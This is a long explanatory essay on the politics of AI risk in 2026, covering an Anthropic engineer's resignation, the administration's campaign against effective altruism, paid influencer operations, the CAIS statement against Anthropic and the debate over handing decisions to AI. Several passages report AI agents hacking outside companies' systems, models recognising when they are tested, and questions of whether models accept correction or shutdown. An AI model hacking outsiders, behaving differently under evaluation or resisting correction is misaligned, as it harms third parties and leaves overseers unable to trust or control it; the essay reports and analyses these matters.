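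Coxon left Anthropic after four months and so gave up his shares, which employees start to own after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Giving up the shares was evidence of sincerity, as Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement had been in 2024, although Mills doesn't say how much Coxon's shares were worth. Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI. They would probably lose value if governments took his advice, which is a further reason to think he meant it.

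### Six days of replies

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. On 9 September he wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

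Hubinger is a senior insider, so his reply supports what Coxon had said about insiders' beliefs. His percentage is a personal estimate of something nobody can measure. His remark about the missing plan deserves more weight, because he was describing the state of his own field of work at the company, which he knows first-hand, and because the admission embarrassed his employer.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, had led its negotiations with Anthropic. On 10 September he told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop", and that fears about data centres and change in general had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms.

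Michael at least answered the claim by suggesting how society might deal with the danger. His answer is reasonable for some harms, because customers will leave a company whose product leaks their data. Markets do much less to prevent harm to people who never bought the product, and extinction would be the extreme case. Coxon had just accused Anthropic of irresponsibility while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court. Michael could easily have used the accusation against Anthropic, but he dismissed it, which suggests he was more concerned with defending the rapid adoption of AI than with attacking Anthropic.

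By 13 September, Amodei, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and set out his own view in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As paddo points out, he still planned to keep building, so two people who largely agreed about the danger had reached opposite decisions about working on AI.

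Coxon's posts clearly prompted Amodei's remark about him, but it is less certain how much they contributed to the wider call. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, say that Altman, Hassabis and Musk spoke up after a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. In July, two months before Coxon resigned, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed the idea of pacing development.

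The hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by David Sacks and other technology investors, spent much of their next episode on the theory that the alarm was an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that three days later, on 14 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, interrupted his on-stage interview at the podcast's conference to take a telephone call from President Trump. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told him, and the audience cheered as Trump called the whole idea a hoax. On social media, Trump compared it to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

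Trump denied the technical claim but gave no evidence about any AI system. By comparing the warnings to his impeachments, he also signaled to his supporters that the warnings were aligned with his opponents.

### The case against slowing down

The administration had better arguments than the word "hoax", mainly competition with China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies did not, China could take the lead in a technology with great military and economic value. Any danger from advanced AI would still arise, but from developers American officials could not regulate.

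Many of the people giving the warnings reason in the same way. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers in the laboratories see the hazards clearly but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Coxon thought that "excessive paranoia of China" helped people justify pushing ahead, but Mills reports no evidence from him that the fear was excessive.

The argument is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. Its force against a short delay depends on the size of the American lead. In a hypothetical case where American models are six months ahead and a new rule holds back each release for 90 days of review, the lead in released models falls to about three months. The lead does not shrink further with each new model, provided that companies can develop the next one during the review. Losing half the lead would still do serious harm if the lead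 matters as much as Sacks believes.

An international slowdown would bind China too, so opponents have to argue that China would refuse or cheat. China might well do either, because each country would need a way to check what the other was doing in its data centres. Forlini reports that Trump quickly rejected the idea.

The other reason was economic. Shares in AI companies had lifted the American stock market, and officials were concerned that a slowdown could bring it down. A crash would hurt pension funds and household savings, and it would come much sooner than most of the catastrophes in the warnings. How much this should count depends on how large the danger is. An official who believed Hubinger's figure would be unlikely to refuse a slowdown for the sake of share prices, unless he also thought it would not help. The economic argument therefore assumes either that the risk is low or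 that a slowdown would not reduce it. The dispute over China supplies an argument for the second assumption, but Trump offered only his own word for the first.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

At about the time of Trump's call, the X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would remain "AI DOMINANT". The White House reposted it. The slogan linked the warnings to a movement that few Americans knew and presented it as foreign to the country, without addressing the technical claim or any particular speaker. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy.

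Scribner quotes Michael as saying on Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". He was attacking the speakers' judgement, and this reply was much less substantial than the one he had given at the conference four or five days earlier. Forlini also lists Hegseth among the officials condemning the movement, but Hegseth's line about "sanctimonious rhetoric" came from his February post about the Pentagon contract, so it was not a reply to Coxon. Readers who see all the quotations together may overestimate how much of the September campaign officials planned.

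The administration was also divided over Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had recently said the company was back on good terms with the government after a "kerfuffle". Michael said he was glad, although he still wanted Anthropic out of the Pentagon.

In the week of 21 September, a memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo report that a political adviser to Trump who did not work there wrote it. The memo said the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had created its network. The first claim is partly true, because donors close to effective altruism paid for much of the AI safety field. The second exaggerates the role of Dario Amodei, who did not found the movement and says he is not a member. Anthropic does, however, have an obvious reason to distance itself from the movement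 now.

The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds", without connecting any of them to Amodei. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. But Musk, who had sided with Sacks in the 2025 quarrel over Anthropic, was also asking for a slowdown, so an adviser who wanted to rebut the request would have had to deal with him too. The memo was suited instead to giving Trump and his supporters a reason to dislike the person most associated with the request.

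In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) criticised Coxon personally, arguing that he had been an effective altruist before he trained a large model. Goertzel wrote that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics, which had reportedly received effective altruist grants. He also wrote that a foundation run by the donors behind Open Philanthropy gave Coxon a scholarship of $20,159 in 2022. That figure came from another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and Goertzel conceded that it was "online gossip" because the detailed records no longer seemed to be public. He accepted that Coxon was a capable engineer and that his fear seemed heartfelt.

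If the biography is right, Coxon's resignation is weaker evidence that the models are alarming than it would be from an engineer who was unworried until he saw them. Someone who expected a catastrophe before he arrived might have resigned whatever he saw. Goertzel also suspected that Coxon had timed his announcement for the greatest effect. He noted that Coxon had told *Time* he hoped to do public work on AI's future, in the style of Kokotajlo's group, so the attention was useful to him. But someone planning carefully for his own benefit would probably have waited two more months for his shares. Coxon's background and motives don't affect whether models recognise tests or whether Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence.

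### AI safety as a new "censorship industry"

Some conservative writers treated the warnings as an attempt at mass manipulation. In *Welcome to the Age of Psyops*, an article on the conservative site PJ Media, Pinsker (2026) called AI doomerism a "psyop", short for psychological operation. Like the *All-In* theory of a campaign, this is an accusation of dishonesty against the people giving the warnings.

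The Foundation for Freedom Online campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, meaning the researchers and officials who worked on disinformation in the social media era. On 21 September, the foundation's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) argued that some of the same people were now moving into AI safety. Its main example was Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested alternatives to restoring or banning Trump's Facebook account, including delaying his posts for seven days and making readers answer comprehension questions before they could see some of them. Two years later, OpenAI put Ovadya on a committee that advised on grants for experiments in public participation in setting rules for AI.

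Ovadya's example supports a real concern about who decides what chatbots may say, but it has little to do with the September warnings. The grants dealt with matters such as how an assistant should treat public figures and disputed opinions, while Coxon and Hubinger were talking about whether people can keep control of AI systems. An engineer can test whether a model breaks out of a closed computer system without taking a view on what the model should say about Trump.

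The foundation had a stronger argument about METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei's supporters wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The foundation objected that the people who define the danger would also officially judge it, and that investors in the laboratories also fund the institutions that assess them. This is a sensible reason to ask for evaluators funded by others. The foundation also complained that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, which is irrelevant to the accuracy of METR's measurements.

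Conservatives who wanted more oversight faced the same accusation. Humans First, a campaign group with founders from the effective altruist world, organised a letter asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed it, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had disguised as a conservative cause.

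Approval before release could become a form of censorship. A government with the power to block a model might use it against models whose politics it disliked, and this administration has already complained about "woke AI". A good law could answer this objection to the remedy by limiting the grounds for refusal. The background of the group's founders helps to explain how the letter came about, but it does not show that Bannon signed without meaning it, because he has his own audience and politics.

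### Who promoted the backlash

The administration and its allies were accusing the safety movement of running a coordinated campaign, and Tyler Johnston accused them of doing the same. He leads the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and publishes Model Republic, where his findings appeared on 25 September. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts that were attacking AI safety. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine became much more frequent immediately after Coxon resigned.

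Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the White House. They included people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, which both favour light regulation. He also found frequent critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who regard fear of AI as industry hype. He conceded that well-funded groups were also promoting the warnings, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

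Johnston's evidence shows that people with a financial or political interest helped spread the attacks, many of them under their own names. It is much weaker evidence of coordination. The attacks increased suddenly after the biggest AI story of the year, but that would be expected if critics were all reacting to the same news. Because Johnston searched for accounts pushing these arguments, his sample also can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. A stronger test of coordination would compare the timing and wording of posts by industry-linked accounts with those of similar critics without such links. Messages in which somebody gave instructions would also be stronger evidence.

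Better evidence of payment came in November, when Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced web links that more than 80 influencers had posted over more than a year. The links passed through an address that appears to belong only to Urban Legend, a marketing company whose terms promised creators a fee for each click or other action. At least two dozen of the campaigns were about AI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that the administration was right about selling chips to China, and some of the articles attacked "AI doomers". Only three promoted a cautious view of AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

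Somebody probably paid for many of these posts, since a tracking link is stronger evidence of payment than a burst of similar opinions. It is less clear who paid. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, which has links to Sacks. The same clients may not have paid for the rest. The campaigns began long before September, so they show that a paid operation against AI critics already existed, but not that it produced the attacks on Coxon.

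In April, Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* had described another such operation. A "reporter" who seemed not to exist emailed an employee of Encode, an advocacy group, on behalf of a website whose AI-generated articles attacked critics of the industry. Johnston found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that works for the political operation associated with OpenAI.

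On 29 October, Wang (2026) made the opposite accusation in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*. The article alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-ordered slowdown. The alleged network included campaign committees, charities, research groups and advocacy organisations. As with Sacks's similar accusation in 2025, shared donors and aims don't prove that anyone directed a campaign.

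### What officials did

After the resignation, on the weekend of 19 September, Trump announced that he would appoint a new AI "czar". Basu reports that Chamath Palihapitiya, an *All-In* host, was among the names under discussion. On 29 September the White House issued an executive order on superintelligence and announced an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

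The order came three weeks after Coxon's posts and 15 days after Trump's telephone call. Public alarm may have forced Trump to act, but a government that expects superintelligence to decide the contest with China would have reason to issue such an order even if it did not fear the technology. An accord with companies also fits the policy that Sacks had designed in Trump's first year. Showing that the warnings caused the order would require drafts that changed after 8 September, or officials who say the alarm changed their minds.

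The White House had also been considering oversight for months. In May, the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials enough that they discussed reviewing the most advanced models before release. Trump had attacked the company by name in February, but the labels did not stop officials from taking its model's abilities seriously. Trump then weakened the plan for a 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders argued that three months was too long for such a fast-moving field and could let China catch up. Whether anyone at Anthropic was an effective altruist seems to have mattered very little in this episode.

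Congress's response during these weeks was mostly talk. Johnston wrote that many lawmakers had begun calling for regulation, and Curi and Caputo described AI safety as a concern of both parties. Some observers told Forlini that attacks on effective altruism could break up the agreement that was forming. Basu reported that people inside the AI companies similarly worried that warnings about catastrophe would come to sound like opposition to Trump.

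Safety advocates had seen the danger of looking partisan before Coxon resigned. In July, Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and receives money from Anthropic, announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). One critique of such efforts, quoted by the Washington Examiner, accused safety groups of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while their staff and donors remained Democratic. Advocates look partisan without conservative support, but if they pay to organise it, that support looks bought.

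### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides were already preparing for the November elections when Coxon resigned. Sacks had backed an operation that planned to spend more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who wanted tougher rules. In *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) calculated from federal records up to 6 November that political committees concerned with AI had spent $72.3 million on candidates. Committees that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and those that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

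Both sides took money from the AI industry. Leading the Future, the largest network for light regulation, received $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and another $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman, while the opposing Public First network received money from Anthropic. The $44.4 million also includes spending by populist groups, which object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself. Federal records of spending on candidates miss some political activity. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent.

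Gage lists the results for the two networks' candidates in a table, which leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future's other winners ran.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First (stricter rules) | 4 won, none lost | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future (light regulation) | 1 won, none lost | none won, 3 lost |

All five Democrats in the table won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so a forecast based only on party would have been right about 12 of the 13 candidates. In one Florida race, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so the candidate from the party that did well nationally beat the one the safety network supported.

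Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave. The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance, one of the populist groups. All five of its targets lost, but four were Republicans. The fifth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is a Democrat, so a swing to his own party can't explain his loss. But that was only one race, and he may have had other problems.

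Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In South Carolina the Democratic Senate candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and won, although Leading the Future had spent at least $3.2 million on the other side. A vote against a data centre is about a large building nearby and doesn't show what the voter thinks about extinction risk from AI or effective altruism.

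The elections therefore provide little evidence that the September campaign changed votes in either direction. They may still affect how partisan the issue looks. Public First had set out to support both parties, but of the nine candidates on Gage's list, the five who won were four Democrats and one Republican, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska.

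## Safety advocates turn on Anthropic, autumn 2026

White House officials had treated Anthropic and the AI safety movement as one camp. In the autumn of 2026, part of that movement turned against the company, and some of the critics' accusations resembled those of David Sacks. They said Anthropic used its warnings to attract money and lobbied for rules that suited it. Sacks had taken this as a reason to dismiss the danger, but most of the safety advocates thought the danger was real and that Anthropic was adding to it.

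### Bengio asks researchers to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an open letter to researchers at the companies building the most capable models, titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not single out Anthropic, writing that Altman and Amodei had both given speeches much like his own to the UN Security Council the week before and that neither had done enough about the risk. He also rejected the argument that American companies must build self-improving AI before China does.

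Bengio wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Critics of effective altruism allege that its ideology leads to bad judgement, but Bengio blamed attachment to one's work, which could also affect researchers with no connection to the movement.

Yoshua Bengio also had something to gain. He had founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it lacked time "and people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His stake in LawZero is a reason for caution about his confidence in it, but it has less bearing on his criticism of the companies. Evan Hubinger, who worked at Anthropic, had partly confirmed that criticism in September by admitting that there was no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

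### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the San Francisco nonprofit that had organised the 2023 extinction-risk statement Amodei signed, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Amodei's company, Anthropic, warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They accused the company of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

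Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the company raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering on record. The Center for AI Safety timed its statement deliberately, and the opening line of *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) refers to the coming offering. The statement had no visible effect on the sale, though large investors had probably placed their orders by then.

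Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reported that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. By 24 November, more than 1,000 had. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Other signatories were Tyler Johnston, who had investigated the September backlash against AI safety, Émile Torres, who calls effective altruism a dangerous cult, and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc. Three years earlier, Verdon had predicted from his Beff Jezos account that nobody would trust doomers again. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything", according to Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

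People in rival camps could sign the same text because signing it doesn't require believing Anthropic's warning. A company that races towards a catastrophe it has predicted is reckless if the prediction is sound, and is misleading people if it doesn't believe the prediction. The signatures are good evidence that people in these camps distrust Anthropic, but they don't show how many of them think AI may escape human control. A few signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Elon Musk's xAI and now runs another company, River AI.

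The accusation about safety pledges has the clearest support. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. According to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, an item in a CAIS newsletter, the company reasoned that it would fall behind other developers while doing little to reduce the overall risk. CAIS answered that looser commitments speed up development, which creates pressure to loosen them further. The statement's claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is less fair, since CAIS itself had covered the change months earlier. But when Coxon resigned in September, the company defended itself by pointing to the same policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development, so few readers would have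 guessed that Anthropic no longer promised to do so unilaterally.

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. It asked for amendments to California's SB 1047 before giving the bill qualified support, and its draft federal bill of October 2026 would have overridden much state law. But Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

In October, Amodei wrote a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions and asked what the company really was. Calvin's list included the dropped commitment, deals for $500 billion in computing power and the draft bill. Amodei called some of these ordinary business and admitted that the company could have handled others better. He also listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological information aggressively and refusing to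 sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who often criticises the company, reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the costs were substantial.

Each item on the two lists is evidence about a different kind of decision, so the lists can't cancel each other out. In February 2026 Anthropic risked billions of dollars by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and in the same month it gave up its promise to pause. The refusal is a reason to believe Anthropic's statements about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but not to think it would stop training a dangerous model while its competitors continued.

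### Shares, donors, careers and beliefs

On the day of the share offering, Connor Williams made a broader accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026). Williams argued that the movement had become too closely tied to AI companies, that it was too willing to let AI take over the future, and that humanists should lead instead. Administration officials had cited Anthropic's links to effective altruism to dismiss the danger, while Williams cited them to argue that effective altruists would fail to prevent it.

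The steps of the argument come from other critics and public records, and the first concerns employees' shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, an employee who owns 0.01% of Anthropic has shares worth $150 million, and would lose $15 million if a law cut the company's value by a tenth. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that the offering had created billionaires and multimillionaires who are effective altruists, are hiding it, or are at least "EA-curious". That last category could include almost anyone in the field, but employees have the same financial incentive whatever they believe.

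Some of this money may reach people who have never worked at the company. Torres predicted in September that the offering would bring the movement billions of dollars. If employees give shares to safety groups, those groups' budgets will depend partly on the share price of a company they ought to scrutinise. Anthropic already gives money directly to Public First, the group that supports stricter rules. Jacobin complains that effective altruists increasingly fund one another. If that is right, a group that offends one donor may also lose funding from that donor's friends.

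People also move between the organisations. Joe Carlsmith led a team at Open Philanthropy that investigated how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. At the end of October 2025 he left to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), where he disclosed that he had shown the text to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but said he was speaking only for himself. A researcher at a charity or grant-maker who hopes for a similar job has a reason to be polite about Anthropic.

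Someone with no shares, grant or job offer might still favour the company because they share its beliefs. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry, but mainly if it is among the leaders. Anyone who accepts this will tend to see Anthropic's growth as good for safety. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in the same publication as Williams's, Hendrycks made a more extreme allegation. He argued that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Amodei's own connection to effective altruism is disputed. eNCA described him as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link.

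Shares, grants and job prospects are real pressures, but Williams also needs evidence that people gave in to them. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics come from the same circles, which suggests that people can resist these pressures. One could test the argument by comparing how safety groups with and without Anthropic-linked money responded to the October draft bill. If the groups with that money were consistently gentler, the argument would be much stronger.

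The conflict of interest gives outsiders more reason to doubt the staff's reassurances than their warnings. An employee with $150 million in shares has a clear reason to say that Anthropic is careful, but less to gain by warning of human extinction, as Hubinger did, unless such warnings make investors think the product is powerful.

### What people lose by leaving

The usual reply to Bengio is that people who leave lose their access to the evidence and their influence over the company. He conceded much of this, writing that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public.

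In an October review, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed with Anthropic that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, though mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. METR also called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying on the published report would have thought too well of Anthropic, and METR was able to correct that impression because it had access to the withheld examples.

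A researcher can leave an AI company and still see some of its evidence by joining an outside evaluator. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and said he would join one, METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. A critic could fairly ask whether evaluators who come from Anthropic still own its shares.

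The larger weakness of this route is that METR depends on companies agreeing to give it access. In September Amodei proposed that leading companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and laptops. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this. But a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, perhaps just when the findings become embarrassing.

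Whether resigning gives an employee more influence is harder to judge. Coxon reached far more people by resigning than he could have as an employee, and Amodei answered him publicly. But a person can resign only once, and a company that loses its most worried employees may become less careful. Employees who stay can affect decisions, as someone at Anthropic presumably did by arguing for delaying Mythos.

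The case for staying is strongest for people who can block a release or who see evidence that no outsider has. It is weakest for someone whose work makes the models more capable, as Coxon's did. The safety researchers Bengio was addressing are in between, because their work may make each model less dangerous while helping the company release the next one sooner.

### The quarrel over handing decisions to AI

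Six days after Williams accused effective altruists of being too open to handing over the future, Axios published a similar accusation about Anthropic. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that executives at other companies were resisting "a common view inside Anthropic". According to unnamed sources, some employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. "Some employees" could mean a small group or most of the staff, so this was weak support for a headline about an "Anthropic vision".

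The article also listed remarks by Amodei. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and in 2024 that AI systems might lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. These remarks are about particular jobs, and most people already let machines do some dangerous jobs. He came closest to describing government by AI in a 2024 essay, where he suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. But he presented this as only one possibility, and he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

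Part of the confusion came from treating people who predicted a handover as if they wanted one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and added that people "don't always think it's good". Someone who expects AI to take over may be campaigning to prevent it or looking forward to it, and a report that treats these as one view makes alarmed people look like enthusiasts.

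Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", but said he had mixed views on letting AI carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

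His distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out the hardest case, in which the task is writing the next AI model. Whoever does that task also shapes the systems that people will later have to control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Amodei acknowledged the problem when he said that using AI too autonomously to build its successors might need limits.

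Rival executives used the subject to present themselves as defenders of humanity. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", just after Anthropic had announced a mathematical breakthrough. Altman had said earlier in the month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei accused such executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said they repeated slogans without doing anything different in their products. Others had accused Amodei of having a commercial motive, and he did have one. Anthropic's shares fell below their first-day price that Wednesday.

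Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against the slogans. Microsoft competes with Anthropic but is reportedly also one of its largest investors, so he was hardly neutral. The executives argued about values, but settling whether their companies differ would require comparing how often their models accept correction or shutdown, and how much of its own AI development each company lets models direct.

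The accusation came from both parties. Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said in an interview that week that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". By late November Amodei had to deny that he trusted AI too much, although in September the administration had portrayed people like him as too frightened of it.

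### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In November, Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to ask Congress for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause. According to *AI leaders beg*, a December Axios article, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as he had called Anthropic's strategy in October 2025.

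The accusation fits the proposals for risk reports and outside evaluation better than it fits the waiting period. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has agreed to let evaluators in, so a law requiring both would add little work for it and more for a less prepared competitor. The waiting period would delay whichever company had the strongest model, and many people in the industry thought that was Anthropic. Competitors could use the time to catch up. A company seeking to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for that, unless it expected to fall behind or thought it could persuade officials to shorten the wait.

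Sacks had raised a more substantial objection in May, when he argued that a 90-day review could help China by causing delay. That objection would apply to the waiting period whatever Amodei's motives, and supporters of the plan have to answer it.

Safety advocates had their own reason to be suspicious, because Anthropic's October draft had set such a high bar for blocking a model. The November plan seems stricter, especially because it would let the government stop risky training. How strict it would be depends on how "risky" is defined and who applies the definition, details that an essay, unlike a bill, can leave open.

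### Exaggerating the danger and ignoring it

Anthropic now faced accusations of both exaggerating and ignoring the danger of AI. These accusations can both be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's leaders tell the public there is a 25% chance of catastrophe when the best evidence supports 5%, but take only the precautions that would make sense if the chance were 0.1%. They would be exaggerating the danger while doing too little about it. But if the danger is a hoax, as Trump says, Anthropic can't be gambling with everyone's lives. Critics who join forces against the company have to decide which of these they mean before they can agree on what it should do.

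The evidence from the autumn supports the accusation of neglect better than the accusation of exaggeration. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and played down some of its own failures. After Claude hacked outsiders' systems, the company wrote to Congress that the cause was a misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but it later retreated from that claim. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September television interview whether he believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei avoided a direct answer and said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement, describes the interview in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He argues that people who choose to build superintelligence because they can't stop the race have a duty to do everything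 they can to change those circumstances.

Anthropic's prospectus contained apocalyptic warnings, but they are weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies that sell shares must disclose serious risks and can be sued if they don't.

A company trying to frighten Congress into passing laws would not normally tell Congress that an alarming incident was a configuration error. That counts against the simplest version of the commercial-motive charge, but not against a narrower version, in which Anthropic emphasizes the dangers of AI in general and plays down the failures of its own models. Comparing how the company describes its own incidents with how it describes similar ones at OpenAI would test the narrower version.

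## How news reports handled the labels and the claims

Few people read Anthropic's letters to Congress or the full text of the statements against the company. Most people learn about such disputes from journalists, who decide whether a report includes the warning, the accusation against the person who gave it, or both.

### What researchers have counted

Researchers have published many content analyses of AI news, in which they check a large set of articles for the same features and count the results, but only a few of these are about AI risk. The main ones did not measure how often reports of a warning also called the speaker a doomer or an effective altruist. Horvathova's master's dissertation, a close reading of selected British articles, is one of the few works entirely about extinction risk in the news.

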